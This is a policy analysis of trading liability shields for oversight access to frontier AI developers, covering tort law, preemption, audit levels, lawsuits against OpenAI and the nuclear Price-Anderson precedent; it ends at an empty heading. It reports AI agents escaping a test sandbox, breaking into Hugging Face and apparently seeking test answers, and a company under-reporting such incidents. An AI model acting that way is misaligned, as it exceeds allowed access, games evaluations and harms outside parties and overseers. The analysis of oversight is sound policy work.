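# Trading regulatory relief or liability protection for government oversight of AI developers

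## What each side gives in these bargains

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2025, American legislators and policy scholars have proposed a trade in which these companies get relief, meaning a legal benefit such as protection from lawsuits, freedom from state laws or a promise of secrecy. In return, the companies grant access, meaning they let an overseer see their models, including unreleased ones, and their records, staff and systems. There are older American precedents in nuclear power, banking and medical devices.

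The idea has moved from papers into AI legislation. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that California had created a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI developers or their models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would combine uniform national standards with independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

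### The lawsuit without any bargain

Much of the relief on offer concerns tort law, the mostly state-level rules that let an injured person recover money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. In a hypothetical case, a criminal with an ordinary paid account asks an AI model for help breaking into the controls of a refrigerated warehouse. The model produces working code, and the criminal uses it to open a valve, releasing ammonia. Maria Reyes, a worker there, suffers lung damage that costs her $3 million in care and lost wages. The police never find the criminal, so Reyes sues the developer.

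Reyes's most natural claim is negligence. Under the elements set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), she must prove that the developer owed her a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused her an injury the law recognises. Duty is easier to prove than breach, since a company already owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as an article in Lawfare explains. To prove breach, she needs evidence that the developer acted carelessly, perhaps by skipping a test that would have exposed the problem. To prove causation, she must show that the attack would have failed without that carelessness, and that the link between the carelessness and her injury is direct enough to count in law. The developer will reply that the criminal caused the harm.

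A plaintiff suing under product liability does not have to prove that the developer was careless. She must show instead that the developer is a commercial seller, that it sold a product, that the product was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect injured her. These rules fit AI awkwardly. A company that uses a model only internally has not sold it, and Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, counts such internal deployment among the limits on the doctrine's scope and defends negligence as the better foundation.

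If Reyes wins, she can recover her losses and perhaps a sum for pain. She may also receive punitive damages if the company's conduct was egregious. In discovery, the stage before trial, she can demand relevant documents and testimony from the company. Litigation is therefore a way to get information from a company, but it is slow and begins only after somebody is hurt.

### How relief changes the suit

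An immunity ends Reyes's case near the start, even if she has emails in which engineers warned that the model would write such code. *Removing Torts* (Grey, 2025) lists federal statutes that shield airlines from liability arising from the attacks of 11 September 2001, gun makers from claims over violent crime, and social media platforms from claims over what their users post. The gun statute is closest to her situation, because there too a criminal used the company's product to harm the victim. The list also includes workers' compensation, under which employees generally lose the right to sue their employer but receive a set benefit without having to prove fault, a substitute that an immunity doesn't have to provide.

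Under a liability cap, Reyes must still prove her whole case. If she does, and the cap is $1 million, she collects $1 million of her $3 million loss and bears the other $2 million unless a fund covers it.

An affirmative defence requires the developer to prove that it qualifies for protection. If the statute protects companies that hold a certificate and follow the certifier's standards, the developer must show that it was doing both when the criminal used the model. If it succeeds, Reyes loses even though she has proved negligence. If it had quietly departed from the standards, her suit continues. An early version of California's Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) offered certified developers this defence, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*.

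Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care, but Reyes can try to disprove it. She would have to prove carelessness even without the presumption, so it may change little. Its strength depends on how much evidence the statute requires to overcome it. The engineers' emails, which would not help her against an immunity, might be enough here.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

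Congress can also grant relief by preempting, or displacing, state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Congress may specify in a statute which state laws it displaces, or courts may infer displacement from the statute's structure and purpose, as Adkins, Pepper and Sykes explain in *Federal Preemption* (2023).

A federal floor sets a minimum standard that states may exceed. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law organization, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states adopt pollution standards that are more protective than the federal ones but not weaker. A federal ceiling forbids stricter state rules as well. If Congress required AI developers to publish a safety plan, a state could also require them to admit inspectors if the federal duty were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

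A federal ceiling may also block Reyes's claim, because the claim rests on state law and a verdict for her could amount to a stricter standard than the federal one. Drafters can prevent this with a savings clause, which preserves named parts of state law. Duke University's short guide to preemption (2022) quotes one that leaves existing common-law remedies untouched. Silence in the statute is risky because courts may still find state claims preempted. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), as Adkins and colleagues recount, the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety rules displaced injury claims that the statute's own preemption clause did not cover. Preemption can therefore work as an immunity even if the statute doesn't call it one. Congress can also limit how long preemption lasts, as in the draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*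 (2026).

### What an overseer can see

Documents that a company chooses to publish give the least access and the weakest proof. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely reveals the exact test conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Confidential reports to a regulator can include more detail, but the company still writes them.

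Tests of a finished model go further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines four kinds of access. *Black-box* access lets a tester send inputs and read outputs. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, and *white-box* access opens all of them, including the weights, which are the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model behaves. *Outside-the-box* access covers material about the model, including training data, source code, and the results of internal evaluations. An overseer needs this fourth kind to judge a company's conduct, because no test of a model can establish whether managers overrode a warning about it.

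The most demanding form is standing entry to systems, records and staff. Brundage and colleagues arrange the possibilities in four levels of assurance.

| Level | Duration | What auditors may see | What they can detect | What can escape them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to versions of one system; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
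| 2 | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
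| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that only the first level was achievable immediately and that the second was possible within months. Their very rough estimates were $300,000 to $600,000 per audit for the first level and several million dollars a year for the top two. These sums are small compared with what frontier developers spend. The harder obstacles are confidentiality and, at the top levels, the lack of tools that nobody has built yet.

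Companies sometimes give outsiders deeper access. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that a researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that outsiders find problems a company has missed. But Anthropic had agreed to the exercise, so it doesn't show what would happen at a company that would rather not let them in.

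### Why testing at release misses internal use

Developers use their own models internally to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. A duty to test before release misses much of this use, because it never applies to models that aren't released, and the test may come after a long period of internal work for those that are. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development.

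Testers may also receive a different system from the one employees use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and permissions that no customer gets, such as launching training runs. The company can keep changing such a system without a launch that would prompt another review. Even after a model is released, the version used inside the company may still have those wider permissions.

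A model that has goals its developer did not intend, or that an intruder has compromised, could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the data that trains its successors. There is little evidence about actual practice. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, suggests that internal systems could run with fewer safety constraints than released ones, but presents this as speculation. Regulators can learn about a released model from complaints, independent research and press coverage, but for an internal one they depend on what the company discloses. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, because regulators need information to oversee internal models but could compel companies to provide it only if oversight were already in place.

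### The case for a trade

The argument for offering AI developers something in return for oversight starts with how hard it is to pass a law in the United States that simply requires it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. A year earlier, Axios' *Bill spotlight* had said that voluntary certification in exchange for legal protection could spread through the states because federal regulation looked unlikely.

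California and New York both succeeded in imposing duties on frontier developers through laws enacted in 2025. The laws mainly require reporting, and Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in either. It remains open whether the states have the votes to make developers let inspectors in.

Developers want certainty, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the fullest argument for giving it to them. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that backed SB 813. Under Ball's plan, government would license private bodies to certify developers that volunteer, and certified developers could not be held liable in tort when customers misuse their models. Without such a plan, Ball argues, judges and juries without special expertise will write the first safety standards, in whatever order accidents lead to lawsuits.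 Courts ask whether a harm was foreseeable, and since people use intelligence in everything they do, almost any misuse of an AI model might count as foreseeable. Ball compares AI developers to telephone companies, which fraud victims cannot sue when a caller deceives them.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because a telephone line carries a criminal's words, whereas the model in Reyes's case wrote the code. Ball also concedes that many industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country, so the precedent supports relief only when it comes with strong oversight.

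Ramakrishnan gives a different reason to distrust lawsuits. Society relies on developers to investigate and disclose new risks, but the threat of liability discourages them from doing both, since a written warning can become a plaintiff's best evidence. But Ramakrishnan's remedy is oversight in advance by government or neutral experts, which does not require taking away Reyes's claim. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) comes closer to an exchange, in which responsible developers get reduced liability and regulators get effective oversight.

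### The case against

Reyes has no say in the terms the company and the government agree on. Tort law exists to compensate people like her and to deter and punish carelessness, and a broad immunity weakens all three functions. Ball answers that courts compensate victims badly, since only about half the money awarded in tort litigation reaches them, against an estimated 85 per cent in the federal programme for vaccine injuries. Those figures make a good case for replacing lawsuits with a compensation fund, but Ball's outline doesn't include one.

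Opponents also doubt that the public would get much in return. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing but warn that it could become a checkbox exercise. At the first level of auditing they describe, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. If a statute granted immunity for such an audit, the public would give up damages and legal discovery in exchange for a few weeks of tests. The Reason Foundation instead worries that private certifiers in a nominally voluntary scheme could gain coercive power.

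Much depends on how large the developers' exposure in court really is, since relief from a small risk will not buy much access. The rest depends on the terms, and four questions bring them out:

1. **What may the overseer see?** The answer may be a published summary, a finished model, or the records and internal systems of the whole company, unreleased models included.
2. **When may it look?** Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusions can go stale within days or weeks. A right to enter at any time differs greatly from an appointment before each release.
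3. **What can it do about what it finds?** An inspector who discovers a dangerous model may have power to stop its use, or only to write a report.
4. **Does the company lose the relief if it refuses or deceives?** Financial auditors may draw adverse conclusions when a client withholds records without good reason. A developer whose immunity survives a refusal has little to fear from refusing.

Ball's plan does well at limiting the developer's protection. A developer loses it by behaving recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and a certifier can withdraw it for non-compliance. Even while protected, a developer can be sued for harms from its own internal use of its AI. The plan is weaker on oversight. It requires an audit only once a year, and it lets the certifiers, who compete for the developers' business, decide what they need to see.

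## How much liability frontier developers face and what relief is worth

A developer gains from trading access for legal protection only if the lawsuits it avoids would have cost more than the access does. The best evidence of what those lawsuits could cost comes from OpenAI, which by December 2026 faced suits from ten American states and dozens of private plaintiffs. Most of the cases are too new to have produced a judgment, so any estimate of their total cost is a guess.

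### The suits over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI first, in June 2026. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), and the state seeks damages, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also seeks to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable, and an immunity that covered only the company would not protect him. Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that in September the state asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. Such an order could cost a frontier developer more than any likely award of damages.

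Eight more states, all but one with Republican attorneys general, sued OpenAI on 14 October. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces users' delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They are suing under consumer-protection law, and much of their case concerns what OpenAI told the public. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reported their claim that the company misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants rules that bind the whole industry.

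The private suits look more like the earlier example of Maria Reyes, the warehouse worker. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff pleads strict product liability and negligence, each for both defective design and failure to warn. The negligence claims may survive even if a court decides that ChatGPT is not a product.

Settlements give a rough idea of how much developers could owe. Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle suits by families who blamed its chatbots for harm to their children, but they did not disclose the terms. The largest comparison is Meta's $18 billion settlement in August 2026, which ended a trial over teenage addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state, as Fortune reported. That figure shows how large such litigation can become, but it is a poor forecast of what OpenAI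 will pay, because OpenAI faces far fewer states. Meta also had to adopt new child-safety measures, so the states obtained changes in its conduct without offering it immunity in advance.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models by running them as agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's filing as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, and said they had accessed five customer datasets.

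OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. A duty to test models before release would therefore not have applied. California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the incident either, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

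Hugging Face has the most obvious claim for damages, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, was not suing OpenAI in July, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing and the complete records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026).

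In September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI. It accused the company of knowingly causing unauthorised access to Hugging Face's computers, partly because OpenAI had switched off the agents' cyber safeguards. Lotz reported that the group wants a court order against such practices and argues that responding to the incident diverted its own staff and resources.

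California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its internal testing. In *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that the company has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging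 Face hack*.

The penalties depend heavily on how the court counts violations. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, along with restitution and profits. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted each misled user that way instead, a million users would bring the total to $5 billion. The state also wants orders that would make OpenAI change how it tests models, and these could matter more to the company than the penalties.

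The suit also shows how much an outsider can learn through legal compulsion. California served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported. The California Attorney General complains that the company otherwise supplied little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Even by the state's account, the investigation revealed roughly three times as many incidents as OpenAI had disclosed, and an immunity that ended such investigations would remove that source of information. An inspector already inside the company could have examined the incident records without a dispute over a subpoena.

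### Which claims a safety shield would block

The value of a liability shield depends on which lawsuits it stops, and many of the suits against OpenAI would continue under the plans that scholars and legislators have discussed most. The table shows how a shield like the one in Ball's plan, which covers tort claims over customers' misuse, would affect several claims.

| Claim | Example | Would the shield block it? |
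|---|---|---|
| A customer uses the model to hurt someone else | Reyes's suit | Yes |
| The model harms the person using it | A suit by a user whose delusions the chatbot reinforced | Only if "misuse" covers ordinary conversation |
| The developer's own testing harms an outsider | A damages claim by Hugging Face | No |
| A state enforces consumer-protection law | The suits by the eight states and California | Probably not, unless the statute also restricts public enforcement |
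| A copyright owner objects to the training data | The authors' suit against Anthropic | No |

The last row covers the largest known payment by a frontier developer. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A developer could meet every safety requirement and still owe that money, so counting copyright settlements as "AI liability" overstates what a developer would gain from a safety bargain.

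The third row matters more for oversight. A developer can blame a customer who commits a crime, but the Hugging Face incident involved no customer. A 2025 California law also stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. A developer's legal position may therefore be weakest when its own experiments cause the harm. A legislature that wants access to internal systems could offer protection for internal accidents, which might be worth a good deal to developers. But the victims of those accidents never agreed to use the product, and the developer has more control over its own tests than over what its customers do.

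### What limits the exposure

A developer may pay little even on a claim that no liability shield blocks, because causation is often the hardest element to prove. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit by a woman whose stalker used ChatGPT to write long, authoritative-seeming documents about her and sent them to her family and clients. She argues that ChatGPT let him produce these faster and in greater volume than he otherwise could have. That argument counters the objection that stalkers harassed people before chatbots existed, but she must still persuade a court to hold OpenAI responsible for his choices.

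Contracts also limit some claims. A developer's terms may cap what paying customers can recover at the fees they paid, or send disputes to private arbitration. Being attacked doesn't bind Reyes or Hugging Face's users to those terms, so the contract gives the developer little protection against their claims. But many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which would make it harder for a hacked company to recover the cost of its response than for Reyes to recover her medical bills.

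The law is also unclear on whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother could pursue product-liability claims over the design of the Character.AI app, though not over the ideas its chatbots expressed. The case was among those settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review that distinction.

The last limit, which matters in the worst disasters, is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. If an accident causes $2 trillion of harm and the developer's assets are worth $200 billion, the developer bears at most a tenth of the loss. The threat of a lawsuit then gives it too little reason to prevent the accident, and immunity from the other nine-tenths is worth nothing to it. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power and paired a cap on liability with a scheme for paying victims.

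Insurers, whose premiums might have put a price on the risk, have begun to withdraw. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adopts the broadest exclusion will not cover bodily injury or property damage arising from generative AI under a general liability policy. A developer without cover has to pay such claims itself, which makes legal protection more attractive, especially to smaller companies that one large judgment could bankrupt.

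### A worked valuation

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme for one year in return for a liability shield. All the numbers here are invented. The developer estimates a 2 per cent chance of a $5 billion judgment, which is an expected cost of $100 million. It also expects to pay $50 million in smaller claims and $50 million in legal fees, so its total expected cost is $200 million. The shield would remove 60 per cent of that, so joining would save the developer an expected $120 million.

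Giving inspectors access has three main costs for the company. Each day that a release is delayed costs $10 million in profit. A leak of the company's secrets would cost $10 billion. A damaging finding would cost $400 million in repairs, lost customers and lawsuits not blocked by the liability shield, since a state attorney general might obtain the inspector's report. The scheme could require either a short annual audit or continuous access to internal systems.

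| Invented figures, in $ million | Annual audit | Continuous access |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damages avoided | 90 | 90 |
| Defence costs saved | 30 | 30 |
| Delay (3 days or 8 days) | −30 | −80 |
| Leaks (0.1% or 0.5% chance) | −10 | −50 |
| Damaging findings (5% or 20% chance) | −20 | −80 |
| **Net gain** | **+60** | **−90** |

The developer accepts the audit but refuses continuous access. The audit would no longer be worth accepting if it delayed releases by more than nine days. Auditors' fees are too small to change either decision.

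Even complete immunity would not make continuous access worthwhile for the company, because immunity would save it only $200 million and access costs $210 million. The company would break even under the original shield if the chance of the $5 billion judgment rose from 2 to 5 per cent. Lawmakers could also make access cheaper, for instance by punishing inspectors who leak secrets or by letting inspectors work while the company prepares a release. But they should be wary of reducing the cost of damaging findings, because the public wants access largely to obtain those findings.

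Real companies don't know these probabilities, and some would pay extra to remove a small risk of ruin. The example still shows why a voluntary bargain tends towards light inspection. The shield is worth the same however closely the inspector looks, but each additional system the inspector may enter adds to the company's costs.

### Whether developers want a shield

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was to hold AI's creators liable for what they build (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later, Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, quoted him accusing the labs of warning about a 10 per cent chance of extinction while asking the government for a "liability shield". He refused to give them one, and said that OpenAI's management was responsible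 for the Hugging Face incident.

The evidence that developers asked for a liability shield that month is mainly Bessent's account, and their public statements were different. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just published an essay urging labs to slow down and suggesting that binding safety standards would need the US government's support. Altman told Fortune that governments should put guardrails around the technology. Neither position requires immunity from injury claims, though an agreement among rivals to slow down would raise a separate antitrust problem.

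OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill is firmer evidence of demand for liability protection. Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI supported in spring 2026 and Anthropic opposed, would protect frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Even negligent developers would be protected from their largest claims in return for reports they wrote themselves, without government inspection.

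Since the break-in, several members of Congress have instead pushed to increase AI developers' liability. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, used a hearing on 30 September to promote a forthcoming bill that would make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* described a bipartisan push at the hearing for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models.

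On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the bill would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue. Third parties are those who have no contract with the developer, such as Reyes or Hugging Face. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a plan for catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

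A law of this kind would make liability protection worth more to developers without offering them anything. If it raised the invented company's chance of a $5 billion judgment above 5 per cent, the company would benefit from accepting continuous access in exchange for the same 60 per cent shield. Congress can therefore combine wider liability with a bargain over access, provided it creates the liability first. If it grants the protection while the exposure is still small and uncertain, developers have little reason to accept more than a light audit in return.

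## Nuclear power: capped liability and resident inspectors

American nuclear plants already operate under both halves of the proposed AI trade. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps reactor owners' liability to the public after an accident, and government inspectors work at every plant year-round. But the inspectors arrived about twenty years after the cap, and the government's right to send them came from a law that predates it.

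### Why the industry wanted a cap

The federal government had a monopoly on nuclear power until 1954, when Congress let private companies build and run reactors under federal licences. The companies thought a major accident was very unlikely, but nobody could rule one out, and the possible damages far exceeded what the companies could pay and the roughly $60 million of cover that insurers could offer. Utilities and equipment makers told Congress that they would leave the field unless it limited their liability, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

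The 1957 act required owners of large reactors to buy all the private insurance available and promised up to $500 million of federal money on top. It capped liability at the total, $560 million. Suppliers, such as a company that had sold a faulty valve, had the same protection as the plant's owner. A Duke Power executive testified that he would recommend building reactors even without the act, but that several suppliers had told him they would not take part without it.

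Congress later shifted the government's share of the cost to the industry. In 1975 it required the owner of every large reactor to contribute up to $5 million after a serious accident at any plant in the country. When the eightieth large reactor received its licence in November 1982, these pledges and the private insurance together reached $560 million. The federal commitment to large reactors then effectively ended, as Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors. Congress has extended the act several times, most recently in 2024, by 40 years to the end of 2065.

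### Who pays after an accident

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts. Private insurance pays the first $500 million of damage to the public. The owners of the 95 reactors in the scheme then pay the rest in equal shares per reactor, up to about $158 million each. This charge is called a retrospective premium because owners pay it only after an accident. If the money still falls short, a 5 per cent surcharge adds $7.9 million per reactor. Liability is capped at the sum of all three, about $16.3 billion.

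The table applies these rules to two invented accidents.

| Who pays | $5 billion accident | $30 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's private insurance | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Equal charge on 95 reactors | $4.5 billion ($47.4 million each) | $15.0 billion ($158 million each) |
| Surcharge | None | $0.8 billion ($7.9 million each) |
| Left for Congress to decide | None | $13.7 billion |

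In the smaller accident, a company with ten reactors would owe $474 million even if the accident happened at another company's plant. Owners don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the industry would need two years to pay its share of the smaller accident and more than six to pay the full $158 million per reactor. The annual limit protects the owners' finances but could delay payments to victims.

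Above the cap, the President must send Congress a compensation plan and suggest sources of funding. The act commits Congress to seeking full and prompt compensation but sets no money aside. Victims of the $30 billion accident would therefore have a legal claim to a little over half their losses and only a political promise about the rest. Their own insurance would not help, because American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. The costs of an extreme accident could well exceed the cap. Arceneaux and colleagues collected plant owners' estimates of off-site costs in the most extreme accidents the owners had modelled. The estimates ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion.

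Since 1966 the act has also made some claims easier to win. If the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a substantial release of radiation off the site that causes or will probably cause substantial damage, the defendants lose most of their legal defences. They can't argue that they took reasonable care or that the victim was careless. A victim has to prove only that the released material caused an injury, and what the injury cost. Almost all states have since adopted similar no-fault rules for nuclear accidents, so this provision matters less than it once did.

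### What victims received in return

*Duke Power* began in 1973, when an environmental group, a labour organisation and 40 people living near two planned plants challenged the act. A district court held it unconstitutional, partly because victims received nothing in exchange for the damages they could no longer claim. The Supreme Court reversed. It doubted that the Constitution required any substitute for the right to sue, but found that the act provided a fair one. Victims would have a guaranteed fund and Congress's promise of further help, and they would not have to prove fault. Without the act, they might have won a large judgment against a utility that could not pay it.

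The Court approved an exchange between the nuclear industry and its potential victims, who gave up unlimited damages for more certain payment. Inspection was not part of that exchange. An AI liability shield without a compensation fund, such as the shield in the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, would be much harder to defend on these grounds.

Nine months after the ruling, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, with $42 million going to claims and $29 million to expenses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident.

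This is good evidence that the system can pay modest claims quickly. It is little evidence of how the system would handle a catastrophe, because the accident had no detectable health effects and the payments fit within the $140 million of private cover then available. No accident since has exhausted the private insurance either, so the industry has never had to collect the shared charge.

Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the insurers paid over the public's claims. The cap applies only to liability to the public, so it does not protect an owner from losses like these. The Supreme Court had relied on the same point when it rejected the argument that the cap would make utilities careless.

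### What the cap is worth to reactor owners

The cap is still a subsidy, because without it owners would have to insure against larger accidents or bear the risk themselves. *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) estimates the subsidy's value from the premium insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident. The paper assumes that the premium reflected the true risk, uses both figures to fit a curve showing how likely accidents of each size were, and uses that curve to estimate the expected damage above the cap.

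They put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year under the old $560 million cap. After Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988, their figure fell to $21 million. Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), explain that these figures rest on a misreading of the insurance contracts. If *q* is the damage from one reactor in a year, in millions of dollars, the curve should satisfy two conditions:

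- the average value of min(*q*, 160) is 0.28
- the probability that *q* is at least 10,000 is 0.0000008

The first condition means the insurer expects to pay $280,000 a year and never pays more than $160 million for one accident. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that the insurer paid only when an accident's total damage was below $160 million. Under that assumption, it would pay nothing towards a $10 billion accident, when in fact it would pay the first $160 million. Since the same premium covers more than they thought, it implies a lower risk. With this correction, the subsidy falls to $13.3 million per reactor per year under the old cap and $2.3 million under the new one.

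Heyes, writing in Regulation (2002), called both estimates unreliable, including his own. The method assumes that insurers know the true odds of a disaster, and Heyes thought they did not. His own guess ranged from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. He was more certain that the cap weakens owners' incentive to prevent the worst accidents, which leaves more of that work to the NRC.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

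The NRC's predecessor began stationing inspectors at plants as a trial in 1974. The NRC made the practice permanent in 1977 and assigned 20 inspectors the next year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The accident at Three Mile Island sped up the expansion, and by 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector.

Each nuclear plant had at least two resident inspectors by December 2022, and there were about 150 nationally, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on NRC Resident Inspectors Program*. They visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the company has fixed known problems. Employees can bring safety concerns to them directly. To keep inspectors independent, the NRC moves them to another plant within seven years and discourages them from socialising with plant staff.

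NRC rules give inspectors the same immediate, unescorted access to the plant as regular employees once they meet the security and radiation-safety requirements. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Federal law also requires the NRC to recover nearly all its budget, apart from some excluded activities, through fees on the companies it regulates.

Resident inspection is close to the most demanding kind of access that anyone has proposed for AI, but it can still fail. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to contain the high-pressure coolant. The damage had built up over several years while resident inspectors worked at the site.

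The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known about signs of leaks and corrosion but not recognised their importance. The NRC had also inspected the plant less because it considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer. The company made matters worse by giving the NRC false information. Its operating subsidiary accepted responsibility for this in 2006 and agreed to pay $28 million.

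The NRC was also slow to use its powers. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse by the end of the year so that the company could check for cracks like those found at other plants. The agency instead let the plant run until mid-February. Its inspector general found that a desire to save the company money had strongly influenced the decision. An inspector at an AI developer could likewise overlook a warning in available records, or work for an agency reluctant to interrupt a valuable project.

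### Whether the cap bought the inspectors

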